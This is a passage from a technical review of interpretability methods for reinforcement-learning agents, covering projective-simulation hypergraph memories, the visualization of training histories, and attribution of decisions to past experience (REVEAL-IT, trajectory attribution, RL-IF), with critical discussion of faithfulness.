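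The one-body agent settled near one of the worst possible policies in this game. Always choosing the announced door would have been right in half the rounds, for an average reward of −4.5, and random guessing averages about −9.3. LeMaitre and colleagues believe the agent failed because even the better choices lose points on average. Each use lowered their weights, while hyperedges that the agent never tried kept their starting values. In such a memory, a hyperedge can have a higher weight than its competitors simply because the agent has seldom used it, so the highest weight is not necessarily a record of past success.

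### The computer technician

The third experiment uses the simulated computer technician described at the start. The simulation has ten symptoms, five components, five causes and four fixes. (An appendix gives eight symptoms, but the published weight counts match ten.) The researchers wrote 44 cases, each with an answer key. In each episode the agent receives the symptoms of one case and keeps proposing a diagnosis and a repair until its whole answer matches the key.

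The memory has three layers: symptoms, hypotheses and repairs. Each hypothesis combines a set of components with a set of causes, and each repair combines a set of components with a set of fixes. The restricted agent can combine at most two symptoms, three components and two causes or fixes. This leaves 55 sets of symptoms, 375 hypotheses and 250 repairs, so there are 375 × (55 + 250) = 114,375 weights. Without these limits there are 1,023 sets of symptoms, 961 hypotheses and 465 repairs, which gives 961 × (1,023 + 465) = 1,429,968 weights.

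LeMaitre and colleagues compared the restricted agent with an unrestricted one, which represents standard PS. They also built a version of Q-learning with the same layers, using one table from symptoms to hypotheses and another from hypotheses to repairs. Each step is one complete attempt at diagnosis and repair, so a fully trained agent needs one step per episode.

| Agent | Weights | Average total steps in 600 episodes | Steps per episode |
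|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted MEPS | 114,375 | 16,766 | 28 |
| Unrestricted (standard PS) | 1,429,968 | 35,817 | 60 |
| Layered Q-learning | 1,429,968 | 115,261 | 192 |

The restricted agent therefore made fewer than half as many attempts as standard PS, but it needed more episodes to come close to the maximum reward. It also needed much more computing time because its code was less efficient. The conditions differed slightly, since the researchers began penalizing the restricted agent after 500 steps in an episode and the unrestricted one after 1,000. They suspect that the Q-learning agent was slow because it always takes the option with the highest value and never explores, so it has difficulty adapting to a new case.

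For the customer with disappearing files and visible marks, the correct hypothesis combines {motherboard, solid-state drive} with {physical damage, software damage}, and the correct repair combines the same two components with {replace components}. An untrained agent would guess both correctly once in 375 × 250 = 93,750 attempts. The longest episodes in the experiments took only about 800 steps because the agent receives separate rewards for its hypothesis and its repair, so it can eliminate wrong hypotheses before it has found the right repair.

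In LeMaitre and colleagues' story for this case, a clumsy owner dropped the computer and damaged the motherboard. This caused a software error in the drive, then physical damage to the drive, and finally more damage to the motherboard. None of this sequence is in the agent's memory. The hypothesis doesn't specify which component has which kind of damage. The motherboard might have physical damage and the drive software damage, or the reverse, or one or both might have both kinds, so seven different diagnoses fit it. "Physical and software damage, affecting the motherboard and the drive" is a faithful translation of the hypothesis. If the technician told the customer about the feedback loop, that would be a plausible addition that had no part in the decision.

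### Coherence that the reward trains in

LeMaitre and colleagues present the technician mainly as a demonstration of interpretability, but they measured reward and the number of steps. The paper and its appendices report no user study and no test of faithfulness.

The comparison between agents can't fill this gap. All three have the same kinds of layers and come close to the maximum reward, which requires them to match the same answer key, so they give nearly the same explanations after training. The experiment shows that the restriction reduces the number of attempts needed for learning, but not that MEPS explains a repair better than standard PS or layered Q-learning does. LeMaitre and colleagues argue that the Q-learning agent is conceptually different because it always takes the highest value and so isn't on a random walk. This would make little difference to the customer, since that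 agent also selects a hypothesis and then a repair based on the hypothesis alone. The explanation comes from the middle layer, which any of these methods can have.

The reward shapes the middle layer directly. In preliminary reasoning about the design, LeMaitre and colleagues note that the usual PS rule, which gives the whole walk the same reward, tends to wash out the information about symptoms in intermediate layers. They therefore split the reward into two parts:

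- The hypothesis reward is 5 if the components or causes match the answer key and −10 if they do not, with a small penalty for listing too many.
- The plausibility reward compares the repair with the key in a similar way. It adds 1 if the hypothesis and the repair involve the same components, 0.25 if the repair covers only some of the suspected components, and −2 otherwise. It also adds or subtracts points according to hand-written rules about which fixes suit which causes. Replacing components suits physical damage, for instance, but not malware alone.

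A complete match with the key adds 15 to both parts.

The technician was trained with rewards to replace the damaged part after suspecting physical damage. The agreement between its hypothesis and its repair shows that training worked, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis led to the repair. Two unconnected tables trained on the same answer key, one from symptoms to hypotheses and one from symptoms straight to repairs, would agree just as well, even though the hypothesis would have no effect on the repair. The actual technician does choose its repair from the hypothesis alone, but we know this only from the design of the walk, not from the coherence of the explanation.

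The answer key does have the important benefit of tying each hypothesis label to its ordinary meaning. Without it, an agent rewarded only for the correct repair could use the hypotheses as arbitrary codes, because there are 375 possible hypotheses and only 44 cases. It might reach "replace components" through "malware in the operating system" for every dropped computer and still fix them all. The blank clips of Ried and colleagues had no such key, so people had to work out their meaning afterwards.

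Outside a simulation, the key would be hard to obtain. In the experiment's story, the customer determines the reward, but a real customer can usually judge only whether the computer works again. The rewards for matching components and suitable fixes need almost no key, and LeMaitre and colleagues suggest that they could help the agent with unfamiliar cases. They didn't test this, because the experiment contains only the 44 training cases. These rewards don't depend on the symptoms, so an agent could collect them by diagnosing physical damage to the motherboard and replacing the motherboard for every customer. Used alone, these rewards would train an agent to give coherent explanations, whether or not the explanations are true.

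### Same decisions, different explanations

The restricted hypergraph is a compressed form of a full one. LeMaitre and colleagues prove that for every restricted agent, there is a full hypergraph that gives each decision the same probability as the agent does. The weight of each full hyperedge is the sum of the weights of all the restricted hyperedges that would have the same result.

For example, suppose an agent knows facts x, y and z, and can take action a or action b. Its hyperedges lead from one or two facts to an action, each with a weight of 1. When x and y are active, the agent can reach a from x alone, from y alone or from both together, so the full hyperedge from {x, y} to a has a weight of 3. The same is true of b, so the agent is equally likely to take either action.

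Suppose the agent does a, and the log shows that it used the hyperedge from x alone. With the restricted memory, the explanation is that the agent acted because of x. With the full memory, the only available explanation is that it acted because of x and y together. The two agents behave identically in every situation, so observing their behavior cannot show which explanation applies. Each explanation is faithful to its own agent but would be wrong for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg questioned the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and here it fails even for two versions of one memory.

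The equivalence holds for deciding but not for learning. If the agent receives a reward of 2, the restricted weight from x to a rises from 1 to 3. This raises the full weight from {x, y} to a from 3 to 5, and the weight from {x, z} to a by the same amount. The probability of a when x and z are active goes from 0.50 to 0.63, even if the agent has never met x and z together. An agent that learned with the full hypergraph would change only the weight from {x, y}. Spreading rewards in this way helps the restricted agent generalize, but a strong weight in the constructed hypergraph may not come from any experience with that combination of facts.

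The published proof assumes that each option's probability is its share of the total weight, but all the MEPS agents in the experiments used softmax. The proof is easy to extend to softmax by replacing the sum of the restricted weights with (1/β) ln Σ exp(βh). The same argument then shows that the probabilities agree, although the difference in learning remains.

### Altering a hypothesis in mid-decision

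LeMaitre and colleagues describe a way to test whether the intermediate steps affect the agent's decisions. Because each concept has its own excitation, a person can add or remove excitations by hand during a decision and see what the agent does next. For example, one could change the technician's hypothesis from physical damage to malware and check whether the technician runs an antivirus program instead of replacing parts. The paper presents such interventions as an advantage of the design but reports no results from them.

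Part of the result is predictable for the technician. The technician discards the symptoms, so the altered hypothesis must determine the repair. Under the rule that lets unused excitations stay, the result would be less certain, because a leftover symptom could later move forward and excite the original hypothesis again.

The new repair also might not make sense. At most 44 of the 375 hypotheses are ever correct for a training case. The weights leading from the others reflect only what happened after wrong guesses, so a useful test would need to stay close to the hypotheses the agent has learned to use.

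### What has followed

Later papers from the Innsbruck group mention MEPS or build on related ideas, but they don't report the missing tests. Pazem and colleagues mention that a hypergraph can represent composite percepts and actions, though their predictive agent uses an ordinary graph. Fankhauser and colleagues interpret decisions as walks in which one clip is active at a time.

The original MEPS paper also outlines a version for quantum hardware, in which real particles would serve as the excitations. The intermediate clips would have to remain unobserved while the agent decides, so nobody could log the sequence of configurations, which is the record used to explain the classical version's decisions.

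LeMaitre, who was lead author on MEPS, has since studied what people can read from a very different kind of memory, that of a neural network. In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent*, LeMaitre and Perche (2026) trained neural-network agents to choose when and where to place a quantum detector. The reward depended on how much information the detector shared with a second, fixed one. They averaged five trained agents' scores for possible moves and used the result to reconstruct the paths that light would take. The speed of light they obtained was within 0.01% of the true value.

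The agents had received the coordinates of each placement, and the light paths were already visible as ridges in the reward. LeMaitre and Perche acknowledge that the agents' memory doesn't contain the geometry. The researchers extracted it with outside tools, including a filter to isolate the ridges and an equation whose form they already knew. In MEPS, designers attach the concepts to the clips before training, whereas these researchers looked for a known concept after training and could confirm they had found it because they knew the right answer.

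## Recording and drawing the training history

The final weights don't show how a memory developed, so finding out when an agent picked up a habit requires copies of its memory from earlier in training and a way to compare them.

### One hypergraph per training step

For MEPS agents, LeMaitre and colleagues propose to organize these copies as a dynamic hypergraph. Let T be a set of time labels, such as the numbers of the training steps. For each t in T there is one hypergraph, which they call a leaf:

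G_t = (V_t, E_t, h_t)

Here V_t is the set of clips at time t, E_t is the set of hyperedges between them, and h_t gives each hyperedge its weight. All the leaves are parts of one hypergraph G = (V, E, h), where V is the union of all the V_t and E is the union of all the E_t. Each h_t is h restricted to E_t. The earliest leaf holds the starting weights.

A function can give each hyperedge only one weight, so the definition needs another condition to allow weights to change. LeMaitre and colleagues require that V and E can be divided into separate parts, one for each t. The connection from "physical damage" to "replace components" at step 1 and the same connection at step 2 are then different members of E. This can be done simply by attaching the step number to every clip.

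They describe the shared function as a "sort of glue" that holds the leaves together, and consider it the main difference from earlier definitions of changing graphs. This connection is fairly weak, though, because any series of hypergraphs with numbered clips would satisfy the definition, even if the weights changed at random. In a MEPS agent, the learning rule links each leaf to the next.

The leaves contain weights, but no observations, walks, actions or rewards, which a usable training record would also have to store. After a step with no reward, the weights change only through forgetting, which is the same whichever route the agent took, so the leaves don't show what the agent did on that step.

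Storing the history is a smaller problem than it appears, because only the changes need to be recorded. The researchers switched off forgetting and glow for this experiment, so each step changes at most two of the restricted computer technician's weights, one for the hop to a hypothesis and one for the hop to a repair. The first leaf and a list of about 33,500 changes would hold the full history of 600 episodes (roughly 16,800 steps). Copying all the weights after every step would produce about 1.9 billion numbers.

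LeMaitre and colleagues claim that because MEPS is explainable, the dynamic hypergraph "inherits this explainability", and that people could use it to see how the meaning of parts of the memory changes over time. The claim is sound for any single leaf. Someone could load the technician's memory from step 500 and calculate exactly how likely each repair was at that point. But the weights alone aren't enough to explain why the memory changed between steps 500 and 600.

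LeMaitre and colleagues define the training history but don't show one. Their figures contain learning curves and schematic drawings of memories. They propose storing the hypergraph at each step and visualizing the history with standard methods. They add that much of the necessary infrastructure is underdeveloped even for ordinary projective simulation, such as rules for "graph surgery", which would change the graph itself during training. For now, they suggest controlling the hypergraph's size by adjusting how many clips a hyperedge may contain.

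### Drawing a single leaf

Suppose a small repair agent's memory contains two symptoms, noise and heat, and two repairs, replacing the fan and replacing the drive. It has three hyperedges, and three leaves were saved from its training. The agent chooses each hyperedge with probability proportional to its weight.

| | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of {noise, heat} → fan | 1 | 4 | 8 |
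| Weight of {noise} → fan | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight of {noise} → drive | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of replacing the fan, given noise and heat | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of replacing the fan, given noise alone | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The agent's behaviour for a computer that is both noisy and hot stays the same between leaves 2 and 3, but its usual reason for replacing the fan changes. In leaf 2 the reason is slightly more often the noise alone, and in leaf 3 it is nearly always the noise and heat together. A good drawing of this history should show this change.

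The most familiar drawing is a node-link diagram, with dots for clips and lines for connections. An ordinary line has only two ends, so each hyperedge needs an extra node with lines to all of its clips. One leaf of the repair agent then has four clips, three extra nodes and seven lines. Arrows can show direction, and line thickness can show weight. If the designer leaves out the extra nodes and draws plain arrows from noise and heat to the fan, it looks as if heat alone can lead to a new fan, but the agent has no such connection.

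Another option is to draw a closed curve around the clips of each hyperedge, as in a Venn diagram. This clearly shows which clips belong together, but not which are symptoms and which are repairs. The curve for {noise} → fan would also lie inside the curve for {noise, heat} → fan, as though the first were a special case of the second, when the two compete. With more hyperedges, the curves start to cross. *Structure-Aware Simplification for Hypergraph Visualization* (2024) presents a method for finding unavoidable overlaps, which implies that other overlaps come only from the layout, but a reader can't tell the two kinds apart by looking.

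A matrix avoids crossings. It might have a row for each clip and a column for each hyperedge, with a mark wherever the clip belongs to the hyperedge and the weight at the top of the column. *Visual Analytics for Temporal Hypergraph Model Exploration* (2020) uses a matrix because node-link diagrams and enclosing curves quickly become cluttered. However, structure is harder to see in a matrix. To follow the technician from symptoms to hypothesis to repair, a reader would have to find a column, move along a row to another column, and then find the right row again.

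A timeline can show several leaves in one picture. In *Parallel Aggregated Ordered Hypergraph Visualization* (2019), each node is a horizontal bar and each hyperedge is a vertical line, with dots where it meets its nodes. Time runs from left to right in separate slots. The paper's example shows people named together in 59 legal documents, and participants in a usability study could work out how to read the display on their own. But the repair agent's three slots would be identical if the lines showed only which hyperedges exist, because training changed only the weights.

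### Drawing the changes

Three common ways to show change are to play the snapshots as an animation, print them side by side as small multiples, or subtract one from another and draw the difference.

In an animation of the repair agent, the line from noise to the fan would thicken and then thin again. This is easy to notice with three hyperedges, but a viewer has to remember the first leaf to compare it with the last. Small multiples keep all three leaves in view but leave less space for each. They also need a fixed layout, because a program that arranges each leaf separately may move clips even when nothing has changed.

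A difference view takes up the least space, and its results depend heavily on which leaves the designer subtracts.

| Comparison | {noise, heat} → fan | {noise} → fan | {noise} → drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 2 minus leaf 1 | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 minus leaf 2 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 minus leaf 1 | +7 | 0 | 0 |

The last row omits the agent's temporary habit of replacing the fan whenever it heard a noise. Every row omits the connection to the drive because its weight never changed. Its influence still changed, because a competing connection became stronger and then weaker. Given noise alone, the chance of replacing the drive fell from 0.86 to 0.55 and then returned to 0.86. To show this change, the program would have to subtract probabilities instead of weights, separately for each combination of symptoms.

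### How much people can read

These drawings are manageable because the repair agent has only three hyperedges. Fischer, Frings and colleagues (2021) compared 14 techniques in *Towards a Survey on Static and Dynamic Hypergraph Visualizations*. They found that node-link drawings can handle from a few hyperedges to several dozen, while timelines and matrices can handle several hundred. No technique supported more than about a thousand items. Only six supported change over time, and support for many time steps was very limited. The field had no standard test data or performance measures.

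More recent work describes much the same limits. According to *Interactive Hypergraph Visual Analytics for Exploring Large and Complex Image Collections* (2025), no existing technique works well with thousands of nodes or hyperedges, and the timeline with vertical lines works for fewer than 100 hyperedges. There is also no agreed method for drawing layered hypergraphs like the technician's memory. Di Bartolomeo, Pister and colleagues (2022) note in *Six methods for transforming layered hypergraphs to apply layered graph layout algorithms* that common layout programs handle only ordinary graphs.

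The technician's memory is more than 100 times too large for any of these techniques. Even a picture of one decision would be too large. With two symptoms active, the agent can start from either symptom or both and go to any of 375 hypotheses, so its first hop alone has 1,125 competing hyperedges. The simpler door-guessing game is closer to the practical range. Its two-body agent has 600 hyperedges, which might fit in a matrix, but 10,000 rounds of training would produce 10,000 matrices.

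People can read only smaller drawings when they can't zoom or filter. In *On the Readability of Abstract Set Visualizations*, Wallinger, Jacobsen and colleagues tested three types of static drawing by asking 120 participants questions about musicians and genres, such as which genres an artist belonged to. They judged that simple Venn-style diagrams start to become hard to read at about 30 elements in six sets. Their larger drawings had 60 elements in eight sets, the largest size they found consistently readable on an ordinary monitor. Participants did best with drawings in the style of a metro map, where each set is a coloured line through its members.

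In the experiment, the researchers made the task easier by highlighting the elements that participants needed to find and leaving out questions that the drawings made ambiguous, such as those where one line covered another. The sets also had no weights or directions and didn't change over time, so a training history of the same size would probably be harder to read.

One remedy is to merge parts of a large hypergraph and show simplified versions alongside the original. *Scalable Hypergraph Visualization* (2023) takes this approach and includes a survey of 12 students. Accuracy on individual questions ranged from 50% to 91.7%. In a test with eye tracking, participants spent about half their time on the most simplified of three versions and answered 79.2% of the questions correctly. This suggests they could use the simplified drawings, though 12 people are too few for a precise estimate.

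The best drawing also depends on what the reader wants to know. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (2022) compared three ways to draw ordinary networks, in a study with 150 participants and networks of up to 500 nodes. Its guidelines for choosing among them vary by task and type of network.

### Patterns that come from the drawing

A full history is too large to draw, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. These decisions can create patterns in the drawing that aren't in the data.

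Over three leaves of the repair agent's history, the weight of the joint connection {noise, heat} → fan rises steadily from 1 to 4 to 8. Suppose the designer hides all weights below 5. Leaf 1 then shows only {noise} → drive, and leaf 2 adds {noise} → fan. In leaf 3, {noise} → fan is gone and {noise, heat} → fan appears for the first time, so the agent seems to have suddenly replaced one rule with another. With a threshold of 4, the joint connection would appear in leaf 2, and the change would no longer look like a sudden replacement.

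Filters that remove nodes can be just as misleading. The timeline of legal documents hides anyone who appears in only one document and marks the omission with a small grey dot on the line. This is sensible for a historian interested in long business relationships. The same filter applied to one leaf of the repair agent would hide heat, which belongs to only one hyperedge. The reader would see a line from noise to the fan with an anonymous dot, and would not know that heat distinguishes this reason for choosing the fan from the agent's other one.

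The choice of examples has a similar effect. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used small multiples to show how the visual attention of five game-playing agents developed over a million training steps, with images from steps 0, 100,000, 500,000, 800,000 and 995,000. There are no images from the 400,000 steps between the second and third, so a gradual change in that period would look abrupt. The main text compares only two of the agents, which Pandev chose because they differed most clearly. A reader who saw only those two might think that agents generally fall into two types, although the other three scored between them on most of the reported measures.

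### REVEAL-IT: drawing the updates of a neural network

*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that records training and selects part of the record to draw. Its agents are neural networks, so their nodes have no assigned meanings. The main test is ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out instructions such as heating an egg in the microwave. A task can involve more than ten objects and take a human expert more than 30 steps, so the agent trains on sub-tasks such as "open microwave 1".

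After each update, the system compares the network's new weights with the old ones and records the size of each change:

|X_{T+1} − X_T|

where X_T stands for the weights attached to a node at time T. This is a difference view without plus or minus signs. In the repair agent's final change, one connection gained 4 and another lost 4, and here both would appear as 4. A thick line in a REVEAL-IT drawing therefore shows that a connection changed a lot, but not whether it increased or decreased.

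Two graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, then process the record. The first, the predictor, estimates how much the agent has improved at a sub-task. Ao and colleagues define this learning progress as

P(n, π_t) = R(n, π_t) − R(n, π_{t−1})

where R(n, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect on sub-task n with policy π. The system uses the predictions to choose the next sub-tasks, with some random choices so that it keeps trying others.

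The second network, the explainer, searches for a smaller set of updates that would lead the predictor to the same estimate. It scores every connection, drops those below a threshold and keeps the largest connected piece of what remains. The drawing shows only eight nodes, although the four layers of the network that selects actions have 256.

This procedure finds updates that matter to the predictor, a separate model of the agent's progress. They may not be the updates that matter most to the agent's actions. The drawing also keeps only the largest connected piece, so if training improved two unconnected parts of the network, one of them would be missing.

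Ao and colleagues report that the drawn updates for related sub-tasks overlap. For example, "open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1" share some nodes, which the researchers attribute to knowledge of where the microwave is. That is plausible, but the overlap alone doesn't establish it, because the shared nodes might deal with something else the two sub-tasks have in common, such as standing in the same place.

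The agent completed 80% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 4% for an agent trained with PPO, a standard method, 22% for the best of the vision-language models tested, and 91% for humans. Ao and colleagues don't say whether the PPO agent also trained on sub-tasks. If it didn't, some of the improvement may have come from training on sub-tasks rather than from the way the system chose among them.

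The researchers also added REVEAL-IT to three training methods and tested each on six simpler control problems. Scores rose in 11 of the 18 comparisons and fell in seven, with 10% to 20% fewer training steps.

These results measure how well the agent performs, but a system can help train a good agent without explaining it correctly. The paper's comparison of explanation methods has the same limitation. When the researchers replaced their explainer with two existing ones, the success rate in ALFWorld fell from 80% to 64% with one and 52% with the other. The reason is unclear, because the published algorithm chooses sub-tasks by predicted progress, without using the explainer's selection.

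In another check, which comes closer to testing the explanation, Ao and colleagues measured how many of the selected nodes were active when the agent completed a task, and found that the overlap grew during training. But they had trained the explainer using the active nodes as the correct answers, so the overlap mainly shows that the explainer learned to select those nodes. A node can also be active without affecting the action. A stronger test would be to reverse the highlighted updates and check whether the agent loses the skill. The paper reports neither such a test nor a study of whether people understand the drawings.

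### Abstracted trajectories for people who are not experts

Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) tested their drawings on people in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*. The drawings summarize what an agent did in a single run, so they contain nothing from its memory, but condensing a long run is similar to condensing a training history.

Their program starts with images of an Atari game. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. A second program groups images that are close in both appearance and time, and the middle of each group becomes one "major state". The neural network turns that state back into an image, so the viewer sees a typical scene that may not have occurred in the game. The interface shows the states on a map, which connects them with arrows and places similar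 states near each other, and on a slider, which lines them up in order.

The pilot study had nine participants, all from computer science but none an expert in reinforcement learning. For each of five games, they watched an animation of an agent playing and had to pick the matching run from six options, shown either as abstracted trajectories or as full animations. Takagi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in accuracy, confidence or perceived difficulty.

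They take this as a sign that the summaries keep the important information, but with only nine participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Most participants found the slider useful, but only about half found the map useful, and some complained that it was cluttered. One participant had trouble with the number of missing frames and needed "a mental leap" to connect the groups to the game.

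The task also limits what the study can show. One participant ignored the map and compared the images in each summary with the animation. This is a reasonable way to find the matching run, but it doesn't require understanding why the agent played as it did.

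## Which past experience caused a decision

Suppose a PS agent has just moved left, and we have a complete record of its training, including every observation, walk, reward and weight. The record gives the exact probability of that move and shows how much each past reward added to the weights behind it. But it doesn't directly show what the agent would have done without a particular experience, which is usually what people mean when they ask what caused a decision.

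### A ledger of rewards

How much each reward added follows from the PS update rule. A reward λ adds λ times the edge's glow g to the h-value, and forgetting shrinks that addition by a factor of 1 − γ at every later step. If h₀ is the starting value, repeated substitution gives the h-value after N steps:

h_N − h₀ = Σₙ (1 − γ)^(N−n) λₙ gₙ

The sum runs over all steps n from 1 to N, with one term for each reward. In the arrow game from earlier (γ = 0.1, with three rewards of 1 and a glow of 1 each time), the terms are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They add up to 2.71, so the h-value is 3.71.

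The formula is exact only if the agent never clamps its weights. Under the share rule, LeMaitre and colleagues keep h-values from falling below a minimum, which matters when rewards can be negative. Suppose the minimum is 0, there is no forgetting, and an edge starts at 1. A penalty of 10 followed by a reward of 1 leaves the edge at 1, but the same events in the opposite order leave it at 0. The formula gives −8 in both cases. This problem doesn't arise in the original version of PS, where rewards are never negative.

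Different pasts can produce the same snapshot of the memory, although each snapshot "reflects the past experience" of the agent, as Mautner and colleagues write. The edge would also end at 3.71 after a single reward of 2.71 on the last step, or after a reward of about 3.01 one step earlier with nothing after it. Building the ledger therefore requires the log as well as the final graph.

The ledger also has no entries for steps without a reward, although each of these steps shrinks the earlier entries. This makes "without that experience" ambiguous. If we cancel the second reward in the arrow game but keep the step, the total falls from 2.71 to 1.81. If we delete the step too, the total falls only to 1.9, because the first reward fades for one fewer step.

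### Why the ledger is not the causal effect

Cancelling the first reward removes 0.81 from the ledger, which lowers the h-value to 2.90 and the probability of moving left in round four from 0.79 to 0.74. But this calculation assumes that the agent would still have moved left in rounds two and three. Without the first reward, it would have entered round two with equal weights and moved left with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. A wrong move in round two would have earned nothing, making a correct move in round three less likely too.

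To find the average effect of the first reward, we have to go through every way rounds two and three could have turned out. The results below also follow from the update rule, assuming the attacker always shows the left arrow.

| Probability of moving left in round four | With the first reward | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the logged moves in rounds two and three | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
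| Letting the agent choose again in those rounds | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The average effect is more than twice the ledger's figure, because the first reward also made the later rewards more likely. The ledger credits those rewards entirely to rounds two and three.

An average still doesn't show what would have happened in this particular run. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves left if the number is below the probability of moving left. In round two the number was below 2/3. There is a three-in-four chance that it was also below 1/2, in which case the agent would have moved left even without the first reward. If the log includes the random numbers, someone can rerun the training without that reward and find out. This also requires rerunning the environment, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible in the real world.

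*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem for learning systems that influence their own future data. Replaying logged data with one item missing doesn't generally show the effect of removing that item, because without it the system would have collected different data afterwards. The paper investigates which restrictions on a system's structure let us calculate the effect from the log alone.

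### Retraining without a group of experiences

In a neural network, each experience can change many weights, and the size of each change depends on all the earlier ones, so there is no simple record of what each experience contributed. Researchers instead use training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The most direct method is to remove some of the data, retrain the model and see what changes.

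*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) applied this to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed collection of trajectories and doesn't act until training is over. Removing a trajectory can't change which others the agent sees, so the problem in the arrow game doesn't arise.

Ideally, the researchers would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the action, but that would take far too many rounds of training, so they group similar trajectories first. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering program puts similar lists together. For each group, the researchers train a new agent on everything except that group, with the same starting weights and settings. They attribute the decision to the group whose removal changes the agent's action the most. If several groups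 tie, they choose the one whose removal changes a numerical summary of the data the least.

The method gave sensible results in a small grid-world with 60 trajectories in ten groups. Removing a group changed between 2% and 14% of the agent's actions. The method attributed decisions to only three groups. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the influential groups contained information about reaching goals and avoiding lava. Some of the trajectories that explained a move in one cell were far from that cell, so a search for past visits to the same place would have missed them.

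The results for Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, are harder to accept. The researchers cut 717 trajectories into 30-step pieces and sorted the pieces into eight groups. Removing any one group changed the action 90% to 94% of the time. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two agents that each picked one at random would disagree about 94% of the time. Retraining probably produced a very different agent whichever group was missing. One could check this by retraining on the full data with different starting weights, but the main results include no such comparison.

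When nearly every removal changes the action, the tie-break can strongly influence which group is selected. The two groups that received the most attributions in Seaquest (31% and 26%) were the two whose removal changed the data summary the least. The agents trained without them also had slightly higher estimated returns (87.3 and 89.2) than the original agent (86.0). The published procedure always selects a group, even if no removal changed the action.

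Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid-world to choose the trajectory that best explained a move. In 70% of cases, they chose one that the method had selected. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the other 30% as cases where people failed to identify the real influences, which assumes that the method was right. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

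Two teams have since tried to reproduce the work. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found that three of the four main claims held only partially, and they could not support the fourth, that people can identify the trajectories the method selects. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, were more positive about the method, but their larger human study suggested that people find its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

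Part of the difficulty is choosing what to remove. A long trajectory can contain several behaviours, so *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides trajectories into behavioural segments and attributes actions to those. Removing one group at a time also can't detect shared causes. If the agent can learn to avoid lava from either of two groups, removing only one won't change that behaviour.

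### Estimates within one round of training

Most of the agents in earlier sections learn online, collecting their own data as they go. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies online agents trained with PPO. In each round of PPO, the agent uses its current policy to collect a batch of records (typically 2,048 in the paper's experiments), then updates its network on that batch. Hu and colleagues avoid the feedback between policy and data by considering only one round at a time.

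Their method compares two gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the network's weights would increase some quantity fastest. For a record z and an action a in state s, the score is

I(z) = Σⱼ ⟨∇ log π(a|s), ∇L(z)⟩

where L(z) is the record's contribution to the training objective, the angle brackets denote an inner product, and the sum covers the updates in that round that used z. A positive score means that learning from z pushed the network towards choosing a. A similar score measures whether the record helped the agent earn more reward in general.

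Hu and colleagues used the action score to study how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had gone better than expected or another action had gone worse, largely regardless of the traffic situation. Later, they were mostly records of driving close behind another car. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and were mostly noise. An explanation of the same habit would therefore cite quite different experiences depending on the training round, and a late round might offer no useful explanation.

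The researchers tested the general reward score by removing records with negative scores and repeating the round. This usually improved the agent, while removing a similar number of records at random usually made it worse. Removing the negative-scoring records sometimes failed when ordinary training was also going badly, as in round nine of the driving task. Filtering records in every round let agents match the performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds.

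Some independent evidence also suggested that the scores identify harmful records. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, many of the records with the worst scores had misleading estimates of how good an action was. For example, training would credit the agent for stepping away from the goal.

These tests support the general reward score more than the action score, the one that would explain a particular decision. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a high score doesn't mean the agent would have acted differently without the record.

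### Following an experience across rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, a team that includes Hu and Wu, started from the counterfactual question instead. They define a record's influence as the change in some measure of the final policy if one use of the record is removed and training continues from there, including the collection of new data. Their method estimates this without retraining. It calculates how the removal changes the network's weights at first, then follows that change, Δ, through each later update:

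Δ_new = (I − (η/b)H) Δ_old + B Δ_start

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, b is the number of records in an update, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Like 1 − γ in the PS ledger, the term with H describes how later learning alters the effect of an earlier experience. B accounts for the different data that the altered policy would collect, and Δ_start is the change at the start of the round. In the arrow game, this second term corresponds to the fall from 2/3 to 1/2 in round two.

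In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found that some records that looked harmful over a short horizon were beneficial over a longer one.

They checked the estimates against actual retraining in three environments. In Ant and HalfCheetah, which are simulated walking robots, removing a single record usually has too small an effect to distinguish from the randomness of training. They therefore removed random sets of 4,096 records, about as many as an agent collects in a round in their main experiments. They tested 100 sets and retrained 32 times for each. In FrozenLake they could remove individual records, using 256 retraining runs. The table shows the correlation between estimated and observed effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

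| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one round only | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Across rounds, ignoring changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Across rounds, including changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

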